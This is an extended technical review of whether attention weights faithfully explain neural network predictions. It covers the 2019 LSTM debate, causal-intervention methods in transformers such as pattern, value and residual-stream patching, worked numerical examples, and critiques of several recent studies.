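| Drug reaction tweets | Does the tweet report a side effect? | 0.46–0.49 | 0.31–0.42 |
| Anemia | Acute or chronic, from hospital notes | 0.48–0.50 | 0.47–0.49 |

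Tau counts every pair of words equally, so the many unimportant words in a long text could lower it. Jain and Wallace admit this but doubt that it accounts for the result. Unimportant words should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two agreed with each other considerably better than leave-one-out agreed with attention, except on SNLI. Attention also agreed much better with both measures when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. This suggests that the main cause is the way the LSTM mixes information from different words. For example, the weight at "waste" applies to a hidden state that may also hold information from much of the rest of the review.

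Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the case convincing, but Neely and colleagues did not. They compared five newer methods for scoring words. Across all their models and tasks, the average tau was only 0.22 between these methods and 0.17 between the methods and attention. On DistilBERT, the newer methods agreed less with one another (0.09) than with attention (0.16). Neely and colleagues argue that a ranking of words can capture only a small part of what a model does, so several rankings may disagree and all be faithful. If so, a low correlation does not show that attention is unfaithful.

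Attention does worse in their own figures for the setting that started the dispute, LSTMs that classify a single text. There, the newer methods had an average tau of 0.54 with one another, while attention's agreement with each of them was between 0.10 and 0.25. Some of the newer methods are related, which makes their agreement less impressive, and agreement alone can't show which ranking is right.

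But leave-one-out can count against the heat map without being a standard of truth. People usually read the map as showing that the prediction depended on "waste" more than on other words. Deleting words one at a time tests that claim directly, though imperfectly, because the shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data. The low correlations with leave-one-out are therefore evidence against reading attention weights as a ranking of how much each word mattered. Attention may still correctly describe something else about the model.

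### Different weights, same prediction

If the attention weights explain a prediction, Jain and Wallace argued, then other weights should lead to other predictions. They ran the LSTM on a text, kept the hidden states as they were, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times at random, and recorded the change in output each time. Their measure was the total variation distance,

$$
\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i} |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|
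$$

where *i* runs over the possible answers. With two classes, it is simply the change in the probability of either one. For the film review the median change was 0.006, so half of the shuffles moved the probability by no more than that. They found many other texts where one word had a very large weight and shuffling still made little difference.

They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, allowing a change of 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

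$$
\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}
$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average of the two sets of weights. The divergence is 0 when the sets are identical and about 0.69 when they put all their weight on different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. For the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

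The main exception was the Diabetes task, where changing the attention weights did change the output when the model predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words such as "diabetic" are decisive in those notes, so the prediction changes sharply when the model attends to other words.

The formula for the raw score explains both patterns. The weights matter only to the extent that the hidden states would score differently from one another. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes later work that fits this account. Tutek and Šnajder found that the words in such models all have roughly the same influence on the prediction. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states distinct, and found that attention then gave more faithful explanations.

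The choice of measure also makes the effect look smaller than it is. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 correspond to raw scores of about −4.6 and −3.9, so new weights could remove 15% of the raw score and still count as giving the same prediction. A measure based on raw scores, like the logit difference, would have shown the loss.

### Erasing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith set some attention weights to zero, scaled up the rest so that they still added up to 1, and checked whether the model's prediction changed. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. Their classifiers sorted product, film and business reviews or questions from Yahoo Answers into five or ten classes. Some applied attention to words, others to whole sentences at the final step. Serrano and Smith deliberately made the test easy for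 attention, which only had to rank the importance of the vectors that the attention layer receives, not of the original words.

Serrano and Smith first compared removing the largest attention weight with removing a randomly chosen one. Removing the largest nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. But in the recurrent models that attend to sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84.2% to 89.6% of documents, depending on the dataset. In only 7.6% to 12.2% of documents, removing the largest weight changed the decision and removing the random one did not. This low rate is surprising because many of the documents had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often contain the same evidence, in which case the top sentence may be sufficient for the decision but not necessary.

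Next they removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and compared this with three other orders. The first was random. The second used the gradient of the model's confidence in its answer with respect to each attention weight, not with respect to words as in Jain and Wallace. The third multiplied this gradient by the weight. The attention order changed the decision sooner than the random order, but often later than the gradient order. In every model that mixes words before attending to them, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often changed it slightly sooner still.

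A little algebra shows why the size of a weight is not enough. Let *s* be the raw score for some class, and $s_k$ the score that item *k* would get separately. Erasing item *k* and rescaling the other weights changes the score by

$$
\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k}\,(s - s_k)
$$

Removing an item with half of all the attention doesn't change the score if the item's own score equals the average, whereas removing one with a tenth of the attention lowers the score by 1 if its own score is 9 above the average. The effect depends on both the item's attention weight and the difference between its score and the average. The weight contains no information about that difference, not even whether the item counts for or against the answer, but the gradient does. An item can also have an extreme score and almost no weight, which may be why removing the item ranked highest by gradient changed fewer decisions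 than removing the item with the most attention in 14 of the 24 models. Bibal and colleagues omit this result when they summarise the study as showing that gradients identify important features better.

The gap between removing words in order of attention and in order of gradient depended on how much the model mixed information across words before applying attention. In models with no mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, and far fewer removals changed the decision than in recurrent models that weigh hundreds of words at once. There, Serrano and Smith had to remove a very large share of the words, so the decision did not rest on a short list of highly weighted ones.

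### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the model that computes them. The model learned its weights together with its other parameters, and nobody had shown that a trained model would ever produce the alternatives. The search had also treated each text separately, which made alternatives easy to find because an average IMDb review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and began with six of the seven two-class datasets, leaving out the drug reaction tweets because some were no longer available.

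Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained LSTMs with all attention weights forced to be equal and compared them with LSTMs that learned their weights. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses positive cases or raises false alarms. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia. They concluded that the two news tasks don't need attention, and that shuffling the weights there provides no evidence about explanation. The second conclusion goes slightly too far, because a model trained with attention may still rely on it even if another model can learn the task without it. Finding out whether it does requires intervening on the original model.

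The result for film reviews is also less certain than it looks. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the score on IMDb fell from 0.902 with learned attention weights to 0.879 with equal ones. Neely and colleagues, who left out longer reviews and measured accuracy, found no fall (87.2% with learned weights, 87.4% with equal ones).

The second test measured how much attention weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the same model from eight random starting points and compared the attention weights. On SST, a dataset of single sentences, the weights barely differed between runs. On the Diabetes dataset, they differed a good deal for patients without the diagnosis, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients less remarkable. The test provides a baseline for judging the size of a divergence, but it cannot show whether a model's weights explain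 its predictions.

For the third, they trained a whole new model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

$$
\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)
$$

where *a* is the adversary, *b* is the original, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards greater differences in attention. This answered their own objection, since the adversary computes its attention weights in the normal way from a single set of parameters. On all four remaining datasets they obtained adversaries whose attention diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average and whose F1 was within 0.01 of it. On IMDb, one adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this lends some support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though they show that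 the earlier search had exaggerated how easy.

The last test used the attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights are higher for informative words, they should make this network more accurate.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
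| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| *F1 of that adversary itself* | *0.690* | *0.938* | *0.815* | *0.905* |

The original LSTM's weights helped the simpler network on every dataset, more than the weights it had learned itself. This is good evidence that LSTM attention isn't arbitrary. The adversary's weights did badly except on Anemia, where they worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset's many positive cases and to a few telltale words that are hard for an adversary to avoid. The adversary's attention also stayed closer to the original's on Anemia than on the other datasets.

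The comparison with the adversary is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. On Diabetes, the adversary was a worse classifier than the original (an F1 of 0.690 against 0.775), so it is unsurprising that its weights were a poor guide for the simpler network. The IMDb comparison avoids this problem, because the adversary there classified reviews as well as the original and its weights still misled the simpler network. But training had pushed that adversary's attention away from the words the original weighted heavily. An LSTM can classify well without attending to those words, because neighbouring hidden states carry the same information, whereas the simpler network receives only the words themselves. The weights could therefore accurately record which hidden states the adversary used and still be a bad guide to which words matter.

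### "An" explanation or "the" explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that people use attention as *an* explanation, not as *the* explanation, so finding another set of weights that gives the same prediction does not make the first set false. This is a good reply to the adversarial search, which looks for the most extreme alternative among countless possibilities. If the search succeeds, it refutes only the claim that no other weights could have led to the prediction. Jain and Wallace partly anticipate this point by acknowledging that a model may have several plausible explanations for one output, and that its attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternatives.

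Random shuffling is harder to dismiss. Suppose the claim is that the model called the review negative because it attended to "waste". If most random arrangements of the weights give nearly the same probability, then attending to "waste" was not necessary, and the claim fails even as one explanation among several. We can still make the weaker claim that this arrangement is one of many that suffice. Objecting that the weights belong to a larger trained system doesn't justify the stronger claim, because every intervention overrides whatever normally sets the variable. The objection does raise a concern about off-distribution inputs, since the final layer may receive averages unlike those it received in training.

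However, shuffling does not test whether the *word* "waste" was necessary, because the hidden states stay the same and several of them may already contain information from that word. The 2019 experiments therefore address three separate claims that people tend to confuse when they read a heat map. Shuffling and the adversarial search are about the arrangement of the weights, Serrano and Smith's erasures are about the hidden state at a position, and leave-one-out is about the word itself.

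The trained adversary is a separate model, so its attention weights and the original model's could each describe their own model well. The adversary shows that a model's attention weights can't be inferred from its predictions, but it isn't evidence that the original weights fail to explain the original model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that some authors only require an explanation to be plausible. By that standard, alternative weights are no objection, and researchers should ask people what they think of the heat maps. This argument defends the plausibility of attention weights rather than their faithfulness. On faithfulness, Wiegreffe and Pinter concede a good deal, writing that the existence of adversarial weights should make anyone cautious about treating attention as the one true explanation of a prediction.

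### The argument that attention cannot give causal explanations

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, go further and argue that causal explanations from attention are impossible in principle, whatever the experiment. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which one variable causally explains another if changing the first would change the second while the other relevant causes stay fixed. They call such a change surgical. Attention weights depend on the layers before them, and those layers also affect the output, so in their view nobody can change the weights surgically.

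The shuffling experiment is a counterexample. The hidden states influence the output in two ways, by determining the attention weights and by supplying the content that the layer averages. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights, as the account requires. Because the weights must add up to 1, an experimenter can't raise one without lowering others, but this only limits which changes are possible. Grimsley and colleagues also treat a cause that works only through intermediate steps as resistant to surgical intervention, because holding those steps fixed would block its effect. By that standard, a light switch could not explain why a lamp came on, because it works through the wiring. The experimenter has to hold fixed the other routes to the output, not the steps through which the cause produces its effect.

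A narrower version of their argument is sound. Intervening on the attention weights in an LSTM supports causal claims about those weights, but not about the words in the heat map, because the words also affect the prediction through the hidden states.

They recommend that researchers also look for non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones. Their example is the puzzle of the bridges of Königsberg, where the layout of the bridges explains why nobody can cross each of them exactly once. The formula for the LSTM's raw score can provide a similar explanation. If every hidden state in a review would score below zero on its own, this explains why shuffling the attention weights never changes the prediction.

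### Single texts and pairs of texts

Most of this evidence comes from models that classify one text at a time. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) got different results on tasks that relate two texts, such as translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another. On these tasks, changing the learned attention weights made performance significantly worse, and attention agreed with other measures of importance. Vashishth and colleagues argued that for single texts, the attention layer works more like a gate that scales each input.

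The two kinds of evidence can also disagree, as in the CNN task, where a model reads a question and finds the missing name in a news story. Attention had a tau of only 0.15 with leave-one-out, one of the lowest in the study by Jain and Wallace. Yet Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that randomly shuffling the weights often changed the model's answers. The stories average 761 words. A model can depend heavily on the few weights that pick out the name, while how attention ranks the hundreds of other words, which largely determines tau, hardly affects the answer.

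## Separating attention weights from values, head outputs and the residual stream

In a transformer, unlike in the classifiers of the 2019 dispute, the information one attention head copies can affect every later head. The explanation "the model answered 'Paris' because it attended to 'France'" could mean that a head copied information from the position of "France", that this information favoured "Paris", or that information the model had stored at that position reached the answer by another route. An experimenter can test each claim separately, and one can be true while the others are false.

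### What causes what inside a layer

When a head at position *i* copies from position *j*, the steps depend on one another in this order:

```
residual stream at i ───> query ──┐
                                  ├──> attention weight ──┐
residual stream at j ─┬─> key ────┘                       ├──> head output ──> residual stream at i
                      └─> value ──────────────────────────┘                    (after the layer)
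```

An intervention affects only what the network computes after it. Within a layer, the attention weights and value vectors can each be replaced without changing the other, but replacing the residual stream vector at *j* can change both. The head output then changes the residual stream at *i*, and therefore the queries, keys and values that later layers compute there.

A heat map of attention weights shows only one route by which information reaches the output. Skip connections add each layer's output to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there, so information already at position *i* can reach the final layer without passing through any head. The feed-forward networks (MLP layers) work on one position at a time and transform what the heads have copied there. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) reports that the heads' direct contributions account for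 less than 15% of the variance in the output of a small number-theory model. The heads still matter, because a feed-forward network can use information from another position only if a head has brought it. But the heat map doesn't show what happens to that information afterwards.

Many recent models also share keys and values between heads to save memory. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) compares models including GPT-2, which has separate keys and values for each of the 12 heads in a layer, and Llama 3.2 1B, which has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. Each Llama head still has its own queries and therefore its own attention pattern, but replacing one set of keys or values changes what four heads receive. To test a single head, the experimenter has to replace only that head's copy.

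By the later layers, a position may hold very little about its input word. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, list letters from a row of panels in an image. They copied the residual stream vector at a comma in the list from one run into another, one layer at a time, and inferred from the new answer what the vector held. Up to layer 7, it held little more than the fact that the list already had a letter. Around layers 13 to 18, it held the number of letters so far, and at layers 20 and 21, the panel the list had reached. It then held the next panel, and from layer 30, the next letter. A large attention weight on this comma in layer 25 would therefore not show that punctuation was important.

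### A worked example

Suppose a head can copy from three tokens. Call the change in the logit difference that a token's value vector would cause, if the head gave it a weight of 1, the token's value effect $u_j$. Leaving later layers aside, the head's contribution to the logit difference is

$$
C = \sum_j a_j u_j
$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight. Here are the figures for two runs of the model on different inputs.

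| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Head's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Run A: value effect | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | |
| Run A: weight × value effect | 0.07 | 0.40 | −0.10 | **0.37** |
| Run B: attention weight | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | |
| Run B: value effect | 0.1 | −2.0 | −1.0 | |
| Run B: weight × value effect | 0.02 | −1.40 | −0.10 | **−1.48** |

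In run A, a heat map would shade token 1 darkest, although token 1 contributes only 0.07 of the 0.37. Token 2 contributes 0.40 with a much smaller weight.

Suppose an experimenter deletes token 1 by setting its weight to 0. The contribution falls to 0.30, so the token seems to have helped the answer slightly. If the experimenter also renormalises, as Serrano and Smith did, by scaling up the other weights until they sum to 1, tokens 2 and 3 have weights of 0.667 and 0.333. The contribution then rises to 1.00, so the token seems to have held the answer back. Both results are correct. The first experiment measures what token 1 contributed, and the second measures what the head would have done if it had divided all its attention among the other tokens. A report that doesn't say whether the weights were renormalised can therefore give the wrong sign for token 1's effect.

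Swapping parts between the runs raises another difficulty.

| Weights from | Values from | Contribution | Change from run A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Run A | 0.37 | |
| Run B | Run A | 1.32 | +0.95 |
| Run A | Run B | −0.43 | −0.80 |
| Run B | Run B | −1.48 | −1.85 |

If the two effects simply added up, swapping both would change the contribution by +0.15. It actually changes by −1.85. In general, with a prime for run B,

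$$
C' - C = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,u_j + \sum_j a_j\,(u'_j - u_j) + \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)(u'_j - u_j)
$$

The last sum is the interaction. Here it comes entirely from token 2, whose weight is 0.5 higher in run B and whose value effect is 4.0 lower, which gives the missing 0.5 × −4.0 = −2.00. Swapping the weights therefore raises the contribution by 0.95 if done before swapping the values, but lowers it by 1.05 if done after. When the interaction is this large, we can't attribute a fixed percentage of the difference between the runs to the weights, because their effect depends on which values they multiply.

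### What each intervention tests

The table lists the main interventions. In each case the experimenter starts from run A and takes replacements from run B.

| Intervention | Procedure | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern patch | Copy the head's attention weights from B and keep A's value vectors | The output differs because of where the head copies from |
| Query or key patch | Copy the queries or the keys from B and let the model recompute the weights | The output differs because of one side of the match that sets the weights |
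| Value patch | Copy the value vectors from B and keep A's weights | The output differs because of the content at the positions the head copies from |
| Head-output patch | Copy the head's whole output from B | The output differs because of this head, through its weights, its values or both |
| Blocked attention | Set chosen scores to minus infinity, so that softmax gives those positions no weight | The output depends on a direct transfer between these positions through these heads |
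| Residual-stream patch, weights free | Copy the vector at one position and layer from B and let all later steps run | The output depends on something stored there, by any later route |
| Residual-stream patch, weights frozen | Do the same, but hold all later attention weights at A's values | The stored information affects the output without changing where later heads attend |

Blocking attention to some positions makes softmax rescale the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1. Patching an attention pattern from one input into another requires the positions in the two inputs to correspond. Otherwise, a weight that belonged to a name in one text may be applied to a preposition in the other, making the result meaningless.

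### Where a head copies from, and what it copies

A head-output patch can't show whether the weights or the values carried the effect, because it replaces both. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) designed inputs on which a pattern patch and an output patch should produce different answers. They used small looped transformers, which pass their vectors through the same few layers several times. The models read a list of arrows between nodes and follow them from a starting node. Wu and colleagues also trained a linear map that, when applied to the residual stream, makes a model take one more step in one more loop.

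In one run, the model has reached node C, and the list contains C→D, so it answers D. In a second run, the model has reached A, and the list contains A→B and C→E, so it answers B. Copying the attention pattern from the first run into the second should make the head read the arrow that starts at C, which now leads to E, so the answer should change to E. Copying the head's output instead should change the answer to D.

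Averaged over three graph models, pattern patches gave E in 77.8% of cases and output patches gave D in 80.9%. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on Ouro, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on sentences about people passing a letter to one another. The rates for Ouro were 71.1% and 93.8%. Since E appears in neither original answer, the result is hard to explain unless the pattern selects a position and the values supply the content. Wu and colleagues picked the three graph models because they seemed to take both single and double steps, so the models were not a random sample. The test also counted only inputs on which the model correctly identified its current and next nodes before the patch.

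They then tested which part of attention carried the effect of the linear map. Ouro answered none of 256 eight-step questions correctly without the map and 251 with it. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 selected heads from runs with the map into runs without it gave 248 correct answers. Copying only the values gave none, as did copying patterns from an unrelated set of sentences. In the graph models, copying the patterns raised accuracy from 39.2% to only 61.6%, compared with 99.7% for the map itself, so other changes in the residual stream also mattered.

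Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*. They gave language models a task, a written procedure to follow and a retrieved passage that either supported the procedure or partly conflicted with it. In an example of a conflict, a model that has to write vegan recipes retrieves a tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone. Across nine models, an average of 25.7% of answers followed the procedure when the passage conflicted with it, compared with 78.2% and 72.8% for two kinds of supportive passage.

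To find out how the conflict affected the answer, they reran the conflicting prompt in four open models and, early in the answer, replaced parts of the attention computation with their values from the supportive prompt. They measured how far each replacement moved the model's preference back towards answers that follow the procedure. Replacing attention weights and values together gave the full effect of attention. Across the models, replacing only the values recovered 64.8% to 82.6% of that effect, and replacing only the weights recovered 8.5% to 15.1%.

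As in the worked example, the two shares don't add up to 100%. They total between 77% and 91%, which leaves a moderate interaction. When Jiang and colleagues replaced only what came from the retrieved passage, the shares for one model, Qwen3-14B, were 84.7% and 26.3%, which add up to 111%. The interaction is small enough here to support the conclusion that values carried most of the effect. However, the retrieved passage was worded separately for each condition, so positions may not correspond exactly, which could make the weights' share look too small.

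The conclusion also concerns the preference between answers at one step. When the intervention stayed in place while the model wrote its whole answer, the share of valid answers rose by 5.94 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 5.48 in Qwen3-14B, while random controls produced almost no change. In both models, the share of valid answers differed by almost 60 points between conflicting and fully supportive passages, so this route accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap.

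The two studies are compatible. Wu and colleagues compared runs on the same text, where the right content was available in both and the model had to select it, while Jiang and colleagues compared prompts that contained different content. Whether an effect comes from the weights or the values depends partly on which pair of runs the experimenter chooses, so neither result is a general fact about transformers.

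Jiang and colleagues also show why a weight on a retrieved word is hard to interpret. They found directions in the head outputs that distinguish conflicting from supportive prompts, and removed them on new examples. Removing the directions that came from the retrieved passage's positions moved the preference by 0.11 to 0.22, while removing those that came from all other positions moved it by 0.63 to 0.95. By the time the model started its answer, much of the information about the conflict was in positions that did not contain the conflicting words.

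### Queries, keys and values in a vision-language model

Gandikota and colleagues went further and separated queries from keys. Each image was a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and the question might be "What is the letter inside the star?" They paired each run with another that had a different image and a question about a different shape, such as a heart. They chose the letters so that each kind of information a patch could carry would lead to a different answer.

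At the word "star", copying the queries of eight heads from the run about the heart made the model give the letter inside the heart in its *own* image in 81.0% of cases, so the queries carried the request. Copying the keys that eight heads read from the other image showed that the keys carried the layout. In 83.1% of cases the model chose the panel where the other image had its star and gave the letter that its own image had there. Copying both made the model answer from the panel where the other image had its heart in 95.0% of cases. Copying the image's value vectors at this stage left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases.

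The values matter at a later stage, at the colon after the word "Answer", where a group of 32 heads reads the letter from the image. Copying the queries of these heads moved the answer to the panel from the other run in 74.0% of cases, and copying the image values made the model give the other image's letter in 93.7%. Copying the values at the word "star" had almost no effect, so an experimenter who patched only there would have good evidence for the false claim that values don't matter for this task.

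Most of these results are much better controlled than usual. Gandikota and colleagues ranked the model's 1,152 heads using 200 pairs of runs, used another 100 pairs to choose how many heads to patch, and measured the effect on 500 more. As a control for the main head patches, they also patched the same number of random heads from the same layers, which had almost no effect.

Blocking a head can understate its importance if the same information reaches the model's answer by another route. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the 32 heads at the colon from attending to the image, the model still gave the right answer in 88.2% of cases, because it had also retrieved the letter at other tokens, between "star" and the colon. When they blocked both routes, only 2.6% of answers were still correct. To test whether the 32 heads were sufficient, they blocked all attention to the image except at the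 word "star" and in these heads, and the model still answered 95.1% of questions correctly. With random heads in place of the 32, it answered 4.8% correctly.

Gandikota and colleagues also compared these 32 heads with a published set that other researchers had found by looking at attention patterns while a model described comic strips. The top 100 heads in the published set included 23 of the 32, so the patterns were a useful guide. But patching the queries of all 100 moved the answer in 64.2% of cases, less often than with the 32 heads, and patching their image values moved it in 50.0%. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller set, because Gandikota and colleagues had selected it on this task.

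### Patching the residual stream with attention frozen

When an experimenter replaces a residual stream vector, later heads may copy different content from that position, or they may attend to it more or less than before. Freezing the later attention weights prevents the second change. If the effect then disappears, it depended on a change in where heads attend.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ran this comparison at 18,221 combinations of sentence region and layer, in six small language models. With attention frozen, copying the whole vector kept 90% of its effect, summed over all the combinations. So on these tasks, most of the vectors' effect on the answer doesn't require later heads to attend differently. This may be because the paired sentences often differ in only a word or two, such as a singular and a plural subject, and a model can attend to the same places in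 both.

The result was different for a popular method called distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying only the part of the vector along it makes the model give the answer from the other run. Freezing attention removed 39% of the summed effect. At the verb of one film review, in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole vector moved the answer by 9% of the full difference between the two inputs, while copying only the part along the trained direction moved it by 86%. Freezing attention removed nearly all of this excess, because the trained patch had made later heads attend more to the verb than the whole-vector patch did. An experimenter who saw only the 86% could easily report that the model stores the review's sentiment at the verb and uses it from there. Comparing the result with a patch of the whole vector, and with attention frozen, would reveal the problem.

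Some methods for tracing circuits freeze attention by default. For example, the attribution graphs that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025 show how features influence one another on a particular prompt, with every attention pattern held at its value on that prompt. Each head then becomes a weighted sum with constant weights, so software can calculate how much one feature adds to another. The graph shows what the heads carried between positions but not why they attended there. Later in 2025 the same group added a way to break attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side.

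How much is lost by freezing the attention patterns depends on the task. Freezing them may leave out little on tasks like those of Tanyel and Ayvaz. In Ouro, it would leave out nearly everything of interest, because the attention patterns accounted for almost all the effect of the linear map. A graph with frozen patterns would correctly show which sentence the answer came from, but would not explain why the model selected it.

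### Influence without attention, and attention without influence

Konda's number-theory model is a small transformer that classifies elliptic curves, a kind of equation, into two types. Its input is a sequence of 128 numbers that describe the curve, and a special token collects information from them for the classification. For 200 pairs of curves, one of each type, Konda copied the residual stream vector from the run on one curve into the run on the other, one position at a time. Konda then recorded the fraction of the output difference that each copy restored.

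| Position in the sequence | Fraction restored by patching | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

The most influential position, 31, receives almost no attention, while position 11 receives the most attention but has little influence. Attention picked out the right kind of position but did not rank the positions correctly. The mathematics of these curves implies that prime-numbered positions contain all the information, and in 50 separately trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to primes than to other positions.

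The attention column covers one head of one model, and each layer has four heads, so another head may attend to position 31. Patching the residual stream at a position also tests every route from it, whereas an attention weight describes one step of one route. The patching ranking is also uncertain, because all its effects are small and have no error bars. Konda also finds that the model's most informative neuron weights the inputs by a known formula, under which position 11 should count about twice as much as position 31. The table is good evidence that this head's attention weights don't measure influence, but weaker evidence that position 31 matters most.

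Dangal and Shakya increased attention to function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, which some researchers believe help a model carry context along a sentence. They left the text unchanged and added a constant to the attention score of every such token before softmax, in every head and layer. Before looking at the models' behaviour, they checked that attention had shifted. The average weight on these tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B (16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B (24%).

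Dangal and Shakya measured how much performance falls with distance, and found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. OPT-1.3B improved by about 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse beyond 40, for a net effect near zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse, though it was tested with only two random seeds. They conclude that function words contribute through what the model has computed at their positions, not through the attention they receive.

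Checking that the intervention worked is good practice, because otherwise a null result might only mean that nothing had changed. But the check covered only a distance of five tokens, and the most relevant null results are at 40 to 90. The experiment also tests a narrower claim than the conclusion drawn from it. It shows that adding attention to function words in all heads alike doesn't help these models, but not that the models could do without the attention they already give those words. The extra attention might also help in some heads and hurt in others, with a net effect of zero, which a head-by-head experiment could detect.

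These findings also matter for systems that save memory by discarding tokens that have received little attention. Dangal and Shakya warn that this could remove tokens the model still needs, but did not test any such system.

### A forecasting model that passed a test of faithfulness

Some researchers still report that attention weights are faithful. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) present a model that forecasts hospital measurements, such as creatinine or pH, from the latest readings of many variables. To check its attention weights, they masked the three variables with the most attention and renormalised the remaining weights, which raised the forecast error by 0.0417. Masking the three variables with the least attention hardly changed the error. They conclude that the weights are faithful to the model's predictions.

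The first result does show that, on average, the forecasts depend on the heavily weighted variables as a group, but it's unclear how strongly. If the 0.0417 is on the same scale as the main results table, where the error is 0.226, the error rose by 18%. If it isn't, the rise is about eighteen times the original error, and masking may have pushed the model into states that didn't occur in training.

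The second result adds little, because removing a variable with almost no weight cannot change the weighted average much, whatever its value vector contains. Any model with uneven attention would pass this part of the test. Three randomly chosen variables would have been a fairer comparison, and three that another method ranked highest would have been a harder one. Masking the top three variables also scales up the weights of all the others through renormalisation, which may cause some of the rise in error.

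The design of the model also limits what its attention weights could explain. The model computes them from which variable it is forecasting, how long ago each variable was measured and whether it was measured at all, but not from the measured values. The heat map for a patient with dangerously high lactate would be the same if the lactate were normal and the timing unchanged, so it cannot show that the high reading caused the forecast. The model also adds the forecast variable's latest value at the end, without passing it through attention. Joshi and Hauskrecht ran the masking test on one collection of hospital data and drew their clinical interpretations from another. Their evidence supports the modest claim that the most attended variables together are necessary for accurate forecasts on the data they tested.

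### Direction, size and parked attention

Attention weights are never negative, so a heat map can't distinguish words that support an answer from words that count against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, turned this into a test. For each input, the experimenter finds the item $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight, ignoring signs, then removes it and records the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

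$$
\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}
$$

If the item supported the answer, removing it should lower the model's confidence, so $\Delta C$ should be positive. The explanation fails on that input if its weight for $x^*$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Raw attention weights are all positive, so raw attention fails whenever removing the word or image region with the most attention makes the model more confident.

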